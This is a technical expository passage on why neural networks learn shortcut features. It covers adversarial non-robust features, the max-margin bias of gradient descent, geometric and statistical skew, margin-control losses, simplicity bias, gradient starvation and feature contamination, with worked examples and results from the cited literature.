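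Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed the basic result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but found that it depends largely on alterations that also fool other networks. They obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10 for the random and shifted labels, but only 11.3% and 7.8% when the alterations were designed not to fool other networks. When an attack could change each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful alterations had little effect on other networks trained from different random starting points. With a limit of 8 levels, that share fell to 0.2%, so stronger attacks almost always changed features that the networks shared.

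In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected to calling non-robust features useful. They trained networks by four methods, three of which use no labels, on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, under every method, representations learned from robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of those learned from full images, but representations learned from non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Non-robust features are therefore a poor basis for a general-purpose representation. Supervised ERM can still use them, because it only requires features that predict the label.

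On a rival account, the problem is how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change one feature a lot by slightly activating many unrelated ones. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more overlap meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image network they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure. They suggest that overlap also explains the mislabelled-image result, because the alterations encode mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. If they are right, the predictive information belongs to ordinary features that the network stores in a fragile way.

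The training loss does not penalise reliance on unstable features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on a simplified model of image data, gradient descent on the ordinary loss mainly learns the non-robust features when they are dense and the robust ones are sparse. Removing non-robust features from the data is also difficult. Ilyas and colleagues built training images from the representation of a network trained to resist attacks, and ordinary training on these images produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network was 2.0% accurate under attacks of 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the attack-resistant network. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that reappeared during ordinary training.

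### When an unstable feature is worth using

Whether colour in the worked example is a shortcut or a good clue depends on where the predictor will be used. Colour predicts the label better than shape whenever it matches the label more than 75% of the time. If the match rate will either stay at 90% or fall to 10%, colour has the higher expected accuracy as long as the chance of the fall is below about 19%. Shape is still the better choice for someone who must guard against the worst case.

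Restricting a predictor to causes of the label can also leave it with no features. Horvath's epigenetic clock estimates a person's age from methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA. These marks cannot change how long ago a person was born, so every feature the clock uses is an effect or a correlate of age, the label. Paul and colleagues report that the clock still predicts age remarkably well in many groups of people outside its training data, though sometimes less well for ethnicities absent from that data.

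## Why gradient descent uses a shortcut when a stable feature would suffice

Unlike the epigenetic clock, a network that tells cows from camels has a stable feature available. Shape alone gives zero training error, but so do many other classifiers. In the score $f(x) = w_s s + w_b b$, the weights $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.9)$ all classify every training image correctly, and scaling up any of them brings the logistic loss as close to zero as we like. The data and the loss therefore don't determine how much weight the background gets, so it depends on the optimiser.

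### Gradient descent and the max-margin classifier

The margin of an example is $y f(x)$, the score in favour of its correct label. Training data are linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling weights that separate the data doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without bound under gradient descent, and the predictions depend on the direction in which they grow.

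Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that direction. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest norm $\|w\|$ among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of $\hat{w}$.

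Gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution because of the tail of the loss. Once margins are large, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 10 counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins. The weight vector becomes a combination of those examples alone, which characterises the max-margin solution.

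The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance to the max-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the norm in late training as continuing to grow while the direction slowly rotates.

In the cow and camel example, the max-margin classifier has to satisfy two conditions:

$$w_s + w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(usual background)}, \qquad w_s - w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(unusual background)}.$$

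Adding the inequalities gives $w_s \ge 1$, so the smallest-norm solution is $(1, 0)$. By this theorem, gradient descent should eventually ignore the background, however strong the correlation. Yet networks trained on such data do use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two facts about real training that the four-group example leaves out: some images are harder than others, and training stops after a finite time.

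### Geometric skew: the exceptions are cheap to fit

Suppose the shape value $s$ is close to zero when an animal is half hidden. Suppose also that the hardest of the 950 training images with the usual background has $ys = 0.1$, and the hardest of the 50 with the unusual background has $ys = 0.5$. The larger group has the harder worst case simply because it contains more images.

A classifier that uses only the shape needs $w_s = 10$ to give the hardest image a margin of 1. If it also uses the background, the margin conditions are $0.1 w_s + w_b \ge 1$ and $0.5 w_s - w_b \ge 1$. The smallest-norm solution is $w_s \approx 3.33$ and $w_b \approx 0.67$, with a norm of 3.4 instead of 10, so this is the max-margin classifier. It makes no training errors. But if the hardest image moves to the other background, its margin is $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$ and the classifier mislabels it. On the wrong background,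 the classifier is correct only for animals with a shape value above 0.2.

Real images have many shape features instead of one, so Nagarajan and colleagues state the result in terms of norms. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the smallest norm with which the shape features alone give every minority image (every image with the unusual background) a margin of 1, and let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest norm that does this for all images. They call the gap between the two a geometric skew. For a background feature of $\pm 1$, the max-margin classifier satisfies

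$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1,$$

where the lower bound omits a small term and holds when the skew is large enough.

The upper bound follows because the background lowers every minority margin by $w_b$. The shape weights must therefore give those examples a margin of at least $1 + w_b$, which requires a norm of at least $(1 + w_b)\|w_{\min}\|$. The whole classifier's norm cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, because otherwise the shape-only classifier would have a smaller norm.

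The lower bound comes from comparing the max-margin classifier with one that has a background weight of 1 and twice the minority-only shape weights. If those shape weights misclassify no majority image, the second classifier gives every image a margin of at least 1, with norm $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\min}\|^2}$. The max-margin classifier's norm can be no larger. But its shape weights must supply a margin of $1 - w_b$ on the majority images, which takes a norm of about $(1 - w_b)\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. In the example, $\|w_{\min}\| = 2$ and $\|w_{\text{all}}\| = 10$, so $w_b \ge 1 - \sqrt{17}/10 \approx 0.59$, close to the true 0.67. The published bound is simpler but looser, and gives about 0.1.

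As the correlation approaches 100%, the minority group shrinks, the ratio of norms goes to zero and $w_b$ rises to about 1. Reversing the background then subtracts 2 from a margin of about 1. As the correlation falls towards 50%, the two norms become similar and the upper bound forces $w_b$ towards zero.

The argument depends on the norm growing with the number of images. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this growth for linear classifiers on random features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They did not explain it, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

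They also tested for the effect in tabular health data, using a linear classifier to predict obesity from height, weight, habits and similar features. On the original data, the max-margin classifier barely used the feature for public transport and made no test errors. They then drew a biased sample in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A classifier trained on this sample was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed and 57.2% accurate where they disagreed.

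A geometric skew can arise even when nothing visible correlates with the label. In another experiment, the team tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard type of image network, fell by at least 20 percentage points. They suggest that this happens because each picture appears in both the blue and the green channel, at different strengths. Subtracting green from blue therefore gives a slightly dimmed copy of the picture in a bluish image and a negative of it in a greenish one. A network that recognises cats partly from this difference gains margin on nearly all the training images but loses it on the greenish ones. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

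Many weak shortcuts can also add up to a strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues gave MNIST digits a second channel in which each pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time. Their sum predicted the label almost perfectly, so there was in effect no minority group. When the correlation between these pixels and the label reversed at test time, accuracy fell to zero.

### Statistical skew: early updates absorb the correlation

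Even without hard images, gradient descent takes a long time to discard the background. In the four-group example we can solve for the whole course of training if we use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which resembles the logistic loss at large margins, and very small steps. Let $p$ be the share of images with the usual background. Starting from zero weights, the margins in the two groups grow separately:

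$$w_s + w_b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_s - w_b = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the update follows the average of $yx$. The background weight therefore grows $2p - 1$ times as fast as the shape weight, or 0.9 times as fast when $p = 0.95$. Training never undoes this early growth. The background weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47$, and its influence declines only because the shape weight keeps growing like $\ln t$.

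| Training time $t$ | Training loss | Background weight ÷ shape weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.11 |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls a thousandfold but the ratio only halves. The model classifies a clearly visible cow on sand correctly throughout. It misclassifies a half-hidden one with a shape value of 0.2 at $t = 1{,}000$, but classifies it correctly at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

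Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew, because it depends on how many examples each group has and not on where they lie. They prove a general version for datasets in which the stable features have the same distribution in both groups. The shortcut's share of the score, relative to that of the stable features, is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t},$$

and a lower bound also decays like $1/\ln t$. Both bounds are zero when $p = 0.5$.

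An experiment with duplicated data separates this effect from the geometric one. The control set contains two copies of each image from a set of MNIST digits with no shortcut, one with an added channel that agrees with the label and one with a channel that disagrees. The skewed set repeats the agreeing images until they outnumber the others ten to one. Duplicates add no constraints to the max-margin problem, so both sets have the same max-margin classifier, and any difference between the trained networks must come from the course of training. A fully connected network trained on the skewed set was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than one trained on the control set. The same happened with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images marked with coloured lines.

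The control network for CIFAR-10 was not fully robust either, although its data had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect additional causes specific to how neural networks learn. They prove that the shortcut weight vanishes when both skews are absent, but only for linear classifiers on simple tasks, where the stable features determine the label and are independent of the shortcut within each class.

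### When the shortcut outweighs the stable feature

A small weight on the background does little harm to clear images. To get worse-than-chance accuracy, the shortcut has to outweigh the stable feature, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved that it can. Their input has $d$ coordinates,

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2}).$$

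The first coordinate is $Bz$, where $B > 1$ and the shortcut $z$ equals the label $y = \pm 1$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The second coordinate is a stable feature that always equals $y$. The remaining $d - 2$ coordinates are pure noise, different for every example. The leftover group is the $k$ training examples in which $z \neq y$.

The theorem concerns the max-margin classifier $(w_z, w_y, w_\delta)$ on $n$ training examples. There are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that, for large enough $n$, three conditions suffice:

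$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

With probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut then contributes more to the score than the stable feature ($B w_z > w_y$). On a new example from the leftover group, the two features together push the score toward the wrong side. The noise is equally likely to push it either way, so accuracy on that group is at most 50%.

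The proof compares norms, as in the geometric argument, but here memorised noise takes care of the exceptions. A shortcut weight of $1/B$ gives every majority example a margin of about 1, at almost no cost in norm when $B$ is large. It gives every leftover example a margin of about $-1$, so each of them needs 2 more from somewhere. Set the noise weights to

$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{leftover}} y_i\, \delta_i.$$

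When the classifier is applied to a leftover training example, the sum includes that example's own noise vector, whose inner product with itself is about $d$. Inner products with other examples' noise have mean zero and add up to only about $\sqrt{kd}$. With $\gamma \approx 2/d$, each leftover example's margin therefore rises by about 2, while the majority examples' margins hardly change.

The squared norm of this classifier is about $4k/d + 1/B^2$. If $d = 100k$, that is 0.04 plus a small term for the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the stable feature has a squared norm of 1. Combining the stable feature with noise gives a smaller norm, but Puli and colleagues show that any classifier relying on the stable feature at least as much as on the shortcut has a squared norm of at least about $1/(4 + d/10k)$, or 0.07 in this case. The max-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the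 shortcut than on the stable feature.

These figures ignore random fluctuations, and the proof needs extreme conditions to control them. Its value for $C_1$ is more than five million, so the theorem strictly applies only when there are tens of millions of noise dimensions for each leftover example.

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model in a far more ordinary setting, with 1,000 examples, $d = 300$ and $B = 10$. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. The model reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%, even though a single coordinate gives the label exactly. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate where it was wrong.

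This pattern is consistent with the proof, in which the model uses the shortcut for the majority and memorises noise to fit the rest. But the theorem does not cover this run, because $d/k$ is only about 3. Slow convergence probably contributes too. In the first gradient step, the shortcut's contribution to the score grows 80 times as fast as the stable feature's, because the factor $B$ enters twice. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model may still be far from the max-margin direction. The run shows that ordinary training can fail badly on an easy linear task, but not how much of the failure would remain with unlimited training.

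### Equal margins remove the shortcut

The max-margin problem requires every margin to be at least 1 but sets no upper limit. Using a shortcut makes the margins unequal. For the cows and camels, the margins in the two groups are $w_s + w_b$ and $w_s - w_b$, which are equal only if $w_b = 0$.

Puli and colleagues prove that, on their data, if there are more examples than dimensions, a linear classifier with exactly the same margin $b$ on every training example has weights $(0, b, 0, \dots, 0)$ with probability 1, so it uses only the stable feature. Requiring equal margins gives more equations than unknowns, and because the noise is random, all the equations can hold only if the noise weights are zero. The two groups' margins then differ by $2Bw_z$, so the shortcut weight $w_z$ must also be zero.

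To encourage equal margins, they use losses that fall until the margin reaches some threshold and then rise again, which they call margin-control losses. The simplest adds a penalty on the score to the logistic loss:

$$\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)}) + \lambda f(x)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this loss is smallest at a margin of about 1.2. Once an example's margin exceeds that value, its gradient pushes the margin back down, so the majority examples no longer gain from the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed this penalty in 2021, calling it spectral decoupling, with a different justification. On the synthetic task, all four losses that Puli and colleagues tried brought test accuracy to nearly 100%.

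An ordinary penalty on the weights did not stop the model from relying on the shortcut. In a similar run with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse. Using the stable feature takes a larger weight than using the magnified shortcut, so a tight limit on the weight norm favours the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues then trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and for the penalty above. They chose the training settings in two ways, either using group labels on the validation data or using only class labels.

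| | Ordinary loss, groups known | With penalty, groups known | Ordinary loss, groups unknown | With penalty, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty and the other three losses all helped in every column pair, but the numbers are averages over only two training runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was as large as 9.4 points. Worst-group accuracy also remained far below the near-perfect scores on the synthetic task, so unequal margins are at most part of the problem in real networks.

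The results of ordinary training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and the weight penalty. Puli and colleagues think large values of both make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, which would have an effect like margin control. In the best of these runs, the two groups did have similar losses.

### Does the model have to be large?

An overparameterised model has more parameters than training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that enlarging a model well past the size at which it fits all its training data can raise its error on minority groups while lowering its average error. In simulations and on two image datasets, the effect depended on the size of the majority group and on how noisy the shortcut was.

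One explanation, which has been analysed in a linear setting, is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has to memorise only the 240 training images whose background is misleading. If the features it learns from the bird itself fail on more images than that, using the background requires less memorisation, so training would favour it.

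This explains why giving more weight to minority examples failed in large models while discarding majority examples worked, although the two remedies seem similar. A weight multiplies an example's contribution to the gradient by a constant, and on separable data a small increase in the example's margin cancels it. Weighting therefore leaves the constraints that define the max-margin classifier unchanged, whereas discarding examples removes some of them. If every Waterbirds group shrinks to 56 images, the background is misleading in half of the images instead of 5%, and memorising the exceptions no longer has an advantage. But this leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, and Sagawa and colleagues see a tension between using large models and using all the data.

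Puli and colleagues object that a model doesn't have to be large to fail this way. Their linear model failed with 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, and a corollary of their theorem covers models with fewer parameters than examples. With the proof's constants, the corollary applies only if the leftover group is less than about one example in 100 million, so the experiment is better evidence. It also suggests that the two accounts are compatible, because a model too small to memorise its whole training set may still be large enough to memorise the exceptions. The model in the experiment had 298 noise dimensions for about 100 exceptions.

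The loss function also matters. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that unpenalised least squares learns no spurious correlation when examples outnumber dimensions. On the data of Puli and colleagues, for instance, least squares would recover the stable feature exactly. The squared loss $(1 - m)^2$ is smallest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it, so it is already a margin-control loss.

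The shortcut returns with ridge regularisation, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared loss. The cow and camel data show how. With a 95% match, shape and background have a correlation of 0.9, and for a large sample the best weights are:

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Shape weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A model can split weight between two correlated features, and two moderate weights have a smaller norm than one large one, so a penalty on the norm favours using both. The 2025 paper shows that overparameterisation acts like such a penalty in random-features models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer, even without an explicit penalty. It also proves a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and in-distribution test loss, so some reliance can improve accuracy as long as the distribution stays the same.

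Model size is one of several possible sources of a preference for small weights. Under squared loss, the model learns the shortcut only with a penalty or overparameterisation. Under logistic loss, gradient descent has a built-in preference for small weights, which can lead a model to use the shortcut if it has enough freedom to memorise the exceptions to it.

### From linear models to deep networks

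The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly to a last layer trained on a fixed representation that separates the training data. For networks that learn their representation, proofs need further assumptions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same max-margin bias for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also saw that in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights after training error had reached zero.

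The bias may depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. But Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar max-margin bias for Adam and the related method RMSProp.

We cannot infer from the linear results which features a deep network will use, even if it maximises its margin. In a linear model, the weight norm needed to use a feature depends on the feature's scale and how well it separates the classes. In a deep network, it also depends on how the layers compute the feature. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore used how far the weights moved from their starting point as a rough substitute for the norm. This distance grew with the number of training images, as the geometric argument requires, although on CIFAR-10 it levelled off when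 they used Adam with a decreasing learning rate.

Small networks fail in the same way as the linear models. Puli and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on 3,000 examples of their 100-dimensional synthetic data. It fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes, while networks trained with margin-control losses reached 100%. In these data, however, the stable feature and the shortcut are both given directly as input coordinates. A network trained on photographs has to learn to detect the animal's shape before it can use it, and it may learn to detect green much sooner.

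## Which features networks learn first

When several features predict the label, a neural network tends to learn the one that is easiest to compute, and it may never learn the others. Researchers call this simplicity bias. At first they mostly saw it as an advantage, because it helps explain why networks that could memorise any set of labels still do well on unseen data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how extreme the bias can be.

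### Perfect features that networks ignore

Shah and colleagues built synthetic data in which a coordinate is simpler if a classifier needs fewer cuts along it to separate the two classes. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between $-1$ and $-0.1$, so one cut is enough. In a $k$-slab coordinate, the classes alternate over $k$ intervals, so a classifier needs $k - 1$ cuts.

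One of their datasets has a single linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which determines the label on its own. To find out which ones a trained network uses, they scrambled some of the coordinates, giving each test example the values those coordinates have in another example picked at random. They then measured the network's AUC, which is 1 if every positive example scores higher than every negative one and 0.5 if the ranking is random. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 49 slab coordinates, but fell to 0.5 when they scrambled only the linear one.

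When the team removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs to reach 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. In a similar experiment with images, each photograph had a handwritten digit above it, a zero for every car and a one for every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

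Simplicity bias can also lower in-distribution accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the seven-slab coordinates allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on fresh data, but 49.8% when the linear coordinate was scrambled, which is no better than guessing. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

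Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, using data with a linear coordinate, a three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. In the three-slab coordinate, one class sits at 0 and the other at $-1$ or 1, so the average is zero for both classes. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model, which gains nothing from such a coordinate. By the time the test error is close to zero, the weights on the slab coordinate have hardly moved from their random starting values.

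The bias is harder to test for in natural images, where nobody has a general definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) made this point about the earlier demonstrations and offered a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

The proof does not explain why the network doesn't learn the slabs later. One explanation is gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed the effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss.

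A linear model with two features is enough to see how it works. Suppose both features always point to the correct label, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. Every example then has the margin $m = 3w_1 + w_2$, and with very small steps the weights grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1 + e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

Both rates contain the factor $1/(1 + e^m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. The strong feature always supplies nine tenths of the margin, because its strength multiplies both the growth rate of its weight and that weight's contribution to the score. At $t = 10$ the margin is about 4.6, and the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The weak feature's weight now grows about fifty times more slowly than at the start, even though the model has barely begun to use that feature.

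| Training time $t$ | Weak feature's contribution to the margin, strong feature present | Weak feature's contribution when it is the only feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

If the strong feature reverses in the test data, the model at $t = 10$ gets $-4.1$ from it and $+0.5$ from the weak one, so it misclassifies every example. A model trained on the weak feature alone would classify every example correctly.

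Pezeshki and colleagues proved a more general result for very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights. If two features occur in some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained an ordinary 500-unit network on two crescent-shaped classes of points. When they moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network stopped using the points' vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

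Their remedy is spectral decoupling, the penalty on the score that the previous section described as a way to equalise margins. On Coloured MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalised network's accuracy on blank images with reversed colours was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's, which shows that it had still learned colour. But it was less confident in predictions from colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour. This experiment is weak evidence for starvation because colour is the better predictor in the training data, so ERM would favour it with or without starvation. The team also used the test environment to tune the penalty.

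### Predictivity and availability

In the analysis of gradient starvation, a feature's strength combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Predictivity is the probability that the feature indicates the correct label in training. Availability covers anything that makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity justifies, such as being large in the input or needing few processing steps to extract.

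An earlier experiment showed that a network can prefer an easy feature to a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave a small network an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither input to an XOR correlates with the answer on its own, so there is no simpler pattern to learn first. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label, and the network already preferred it at 80%. The network had only 256 training examples, which probably made it even less likely to use the hard feature.

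They also found that the properties easiest to read from an untrained network can indicate which ones it will learn. They made images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a linear classifier to read each property from the upper layers of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When two properties each predicted the label perfectly, training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Sometimes the other property became harder to read than it had been before training.

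Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently. They drew a shortcut value $z_s$ and a stable value $z_c$, each with a chosen probability of having the same sign as the label, and placed them in a 100-dimensional input,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ controls availability without changing what the input reveals about the label. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied too heavily on the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large, they did so even if it was only 85% predictive. The excess grew with depth.

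A theorem in the same paper describes the trade-off for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distance from the class average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A 90% predictive feature has $\mu = 1.28$ and an 85% predictive one has $\mu = 1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its $\alpha$ is about 24% larger. The theorem relies on several approximations, and it shows which feature the network is more sensitive to but not by how much.

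According to the theorem, linear networks have no such preference, and they showed little of it in the experiments. The linear model of Puli and colleagues did rely on a magnified shortcut, but it could use noise dimensions to memorise the exceptions. The inputs here vary in only two directions, so they have no noise dimensions for memorising exceptions.

Availability matters in images too. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and the network relied too much on the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. When they made the backgrounds in Waterbirds more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the birds, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy.

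Availability is hard to measure in ordinary data, where researchers can't set it by hand. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises when the shortcut becomes more predictive, so it does not fully separate availability from predictiveness. More fundamentally, *Position* suggests that networks may be biased towards patterns that are frequent in the training data rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns may just tend to be simple.

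### Features that do not predict the label at all

In every case so far, the unstable feature predicted the label during training. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks also learn features with no relation to the label, so removing every spurious correlation from the data would not be enough to prevent brittle representations.

The cause is that a ReLU neuron learns only from examples on which it is active. Suppose a neuron has begun to respond to cows and is active on 90% of cow images and 10% of camel images. Suppose also that brightness averages 0.5 in both classes. Cow images push the neuron's weight on brightness up, and camel images push it down. With equally many of each, the net push is proportional to

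$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;-\; \tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

The neuron therefore learns to respond to brightness as well as to cows. Neurons that respond to camels also learn to respond to brightness, for the same reason. This does no harm in training, but in a much darker test set the inputs to all these neurons may fall below zero. If they do, the neurons output zero, and the network loses the information about shape as well as brightness. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, so the two pushes are equal and cancel.

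Zhang and colleagues proved that the training risk of a two-layer ReLU network can approach zero while its risk after a shift in the background features does not. This holds even when the stable features determine the label, the background features are independent of the label, and training includes weight decay. The proof assumes a severe shift, in which many background features change sign together.

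In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a 2021 image model that learned from captioned pictures and copes unusually well with distribution shift. They trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce the representations of CLIP and similar models. The copies did about as well as the originals in-distribution, but on shifted test sets related to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their advantage over ordinary networks was only about half as large. The researchers argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because they should affect copy and original alike. This argument is not convincing, because a copy that sees cows mostly on grass can use the grass to predict CLIP's representation of a cow, even if CLIP itself uses the shape.

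The theorem therefore supports the mechanism more strongly than the experiment supports its importance in practice. Zhang and colleagues also found that neurons in the trained image networks each respond to only a few classes, as the theory requires. They conjecture that diverse pretraining makes background features combine more linearly with stable ones, so that a change in the background no longer switches the stable features off.

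### What changes the order of learning

*Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature before the full task reduces the easy feature's advantage in the representation but does not eliminate it. Learning order therefore explains only part of that advantage. A non-linear feature can also be represented in many different ways, which spreads it more thinly over the network's dimensions.

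The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also has a large effect on which features a network relies on. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on several datasets with shortcuts and found that high learning rates made them rely more on the stable features. On a version of Coloured MNIST in which the digit always determines the label, the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet18 and 31 for the larger ResNet50. The learning rate also mattered for a pretrained image transformer on CelebA.

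They attribute this to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, and a high learning rate makes its scores grow quickly. Suppose colour matches the label on 97.5% of the images. Under logistic loss, the exceptions supply about 16% of the total gradient if the scores are $\pm 2$, but about 91% if the scores are $\pm 6$, because the other images then have almost no loss left. The large updates that follow disrupt the network's reliance on colour. With a low learning rate, the network has time to memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut.

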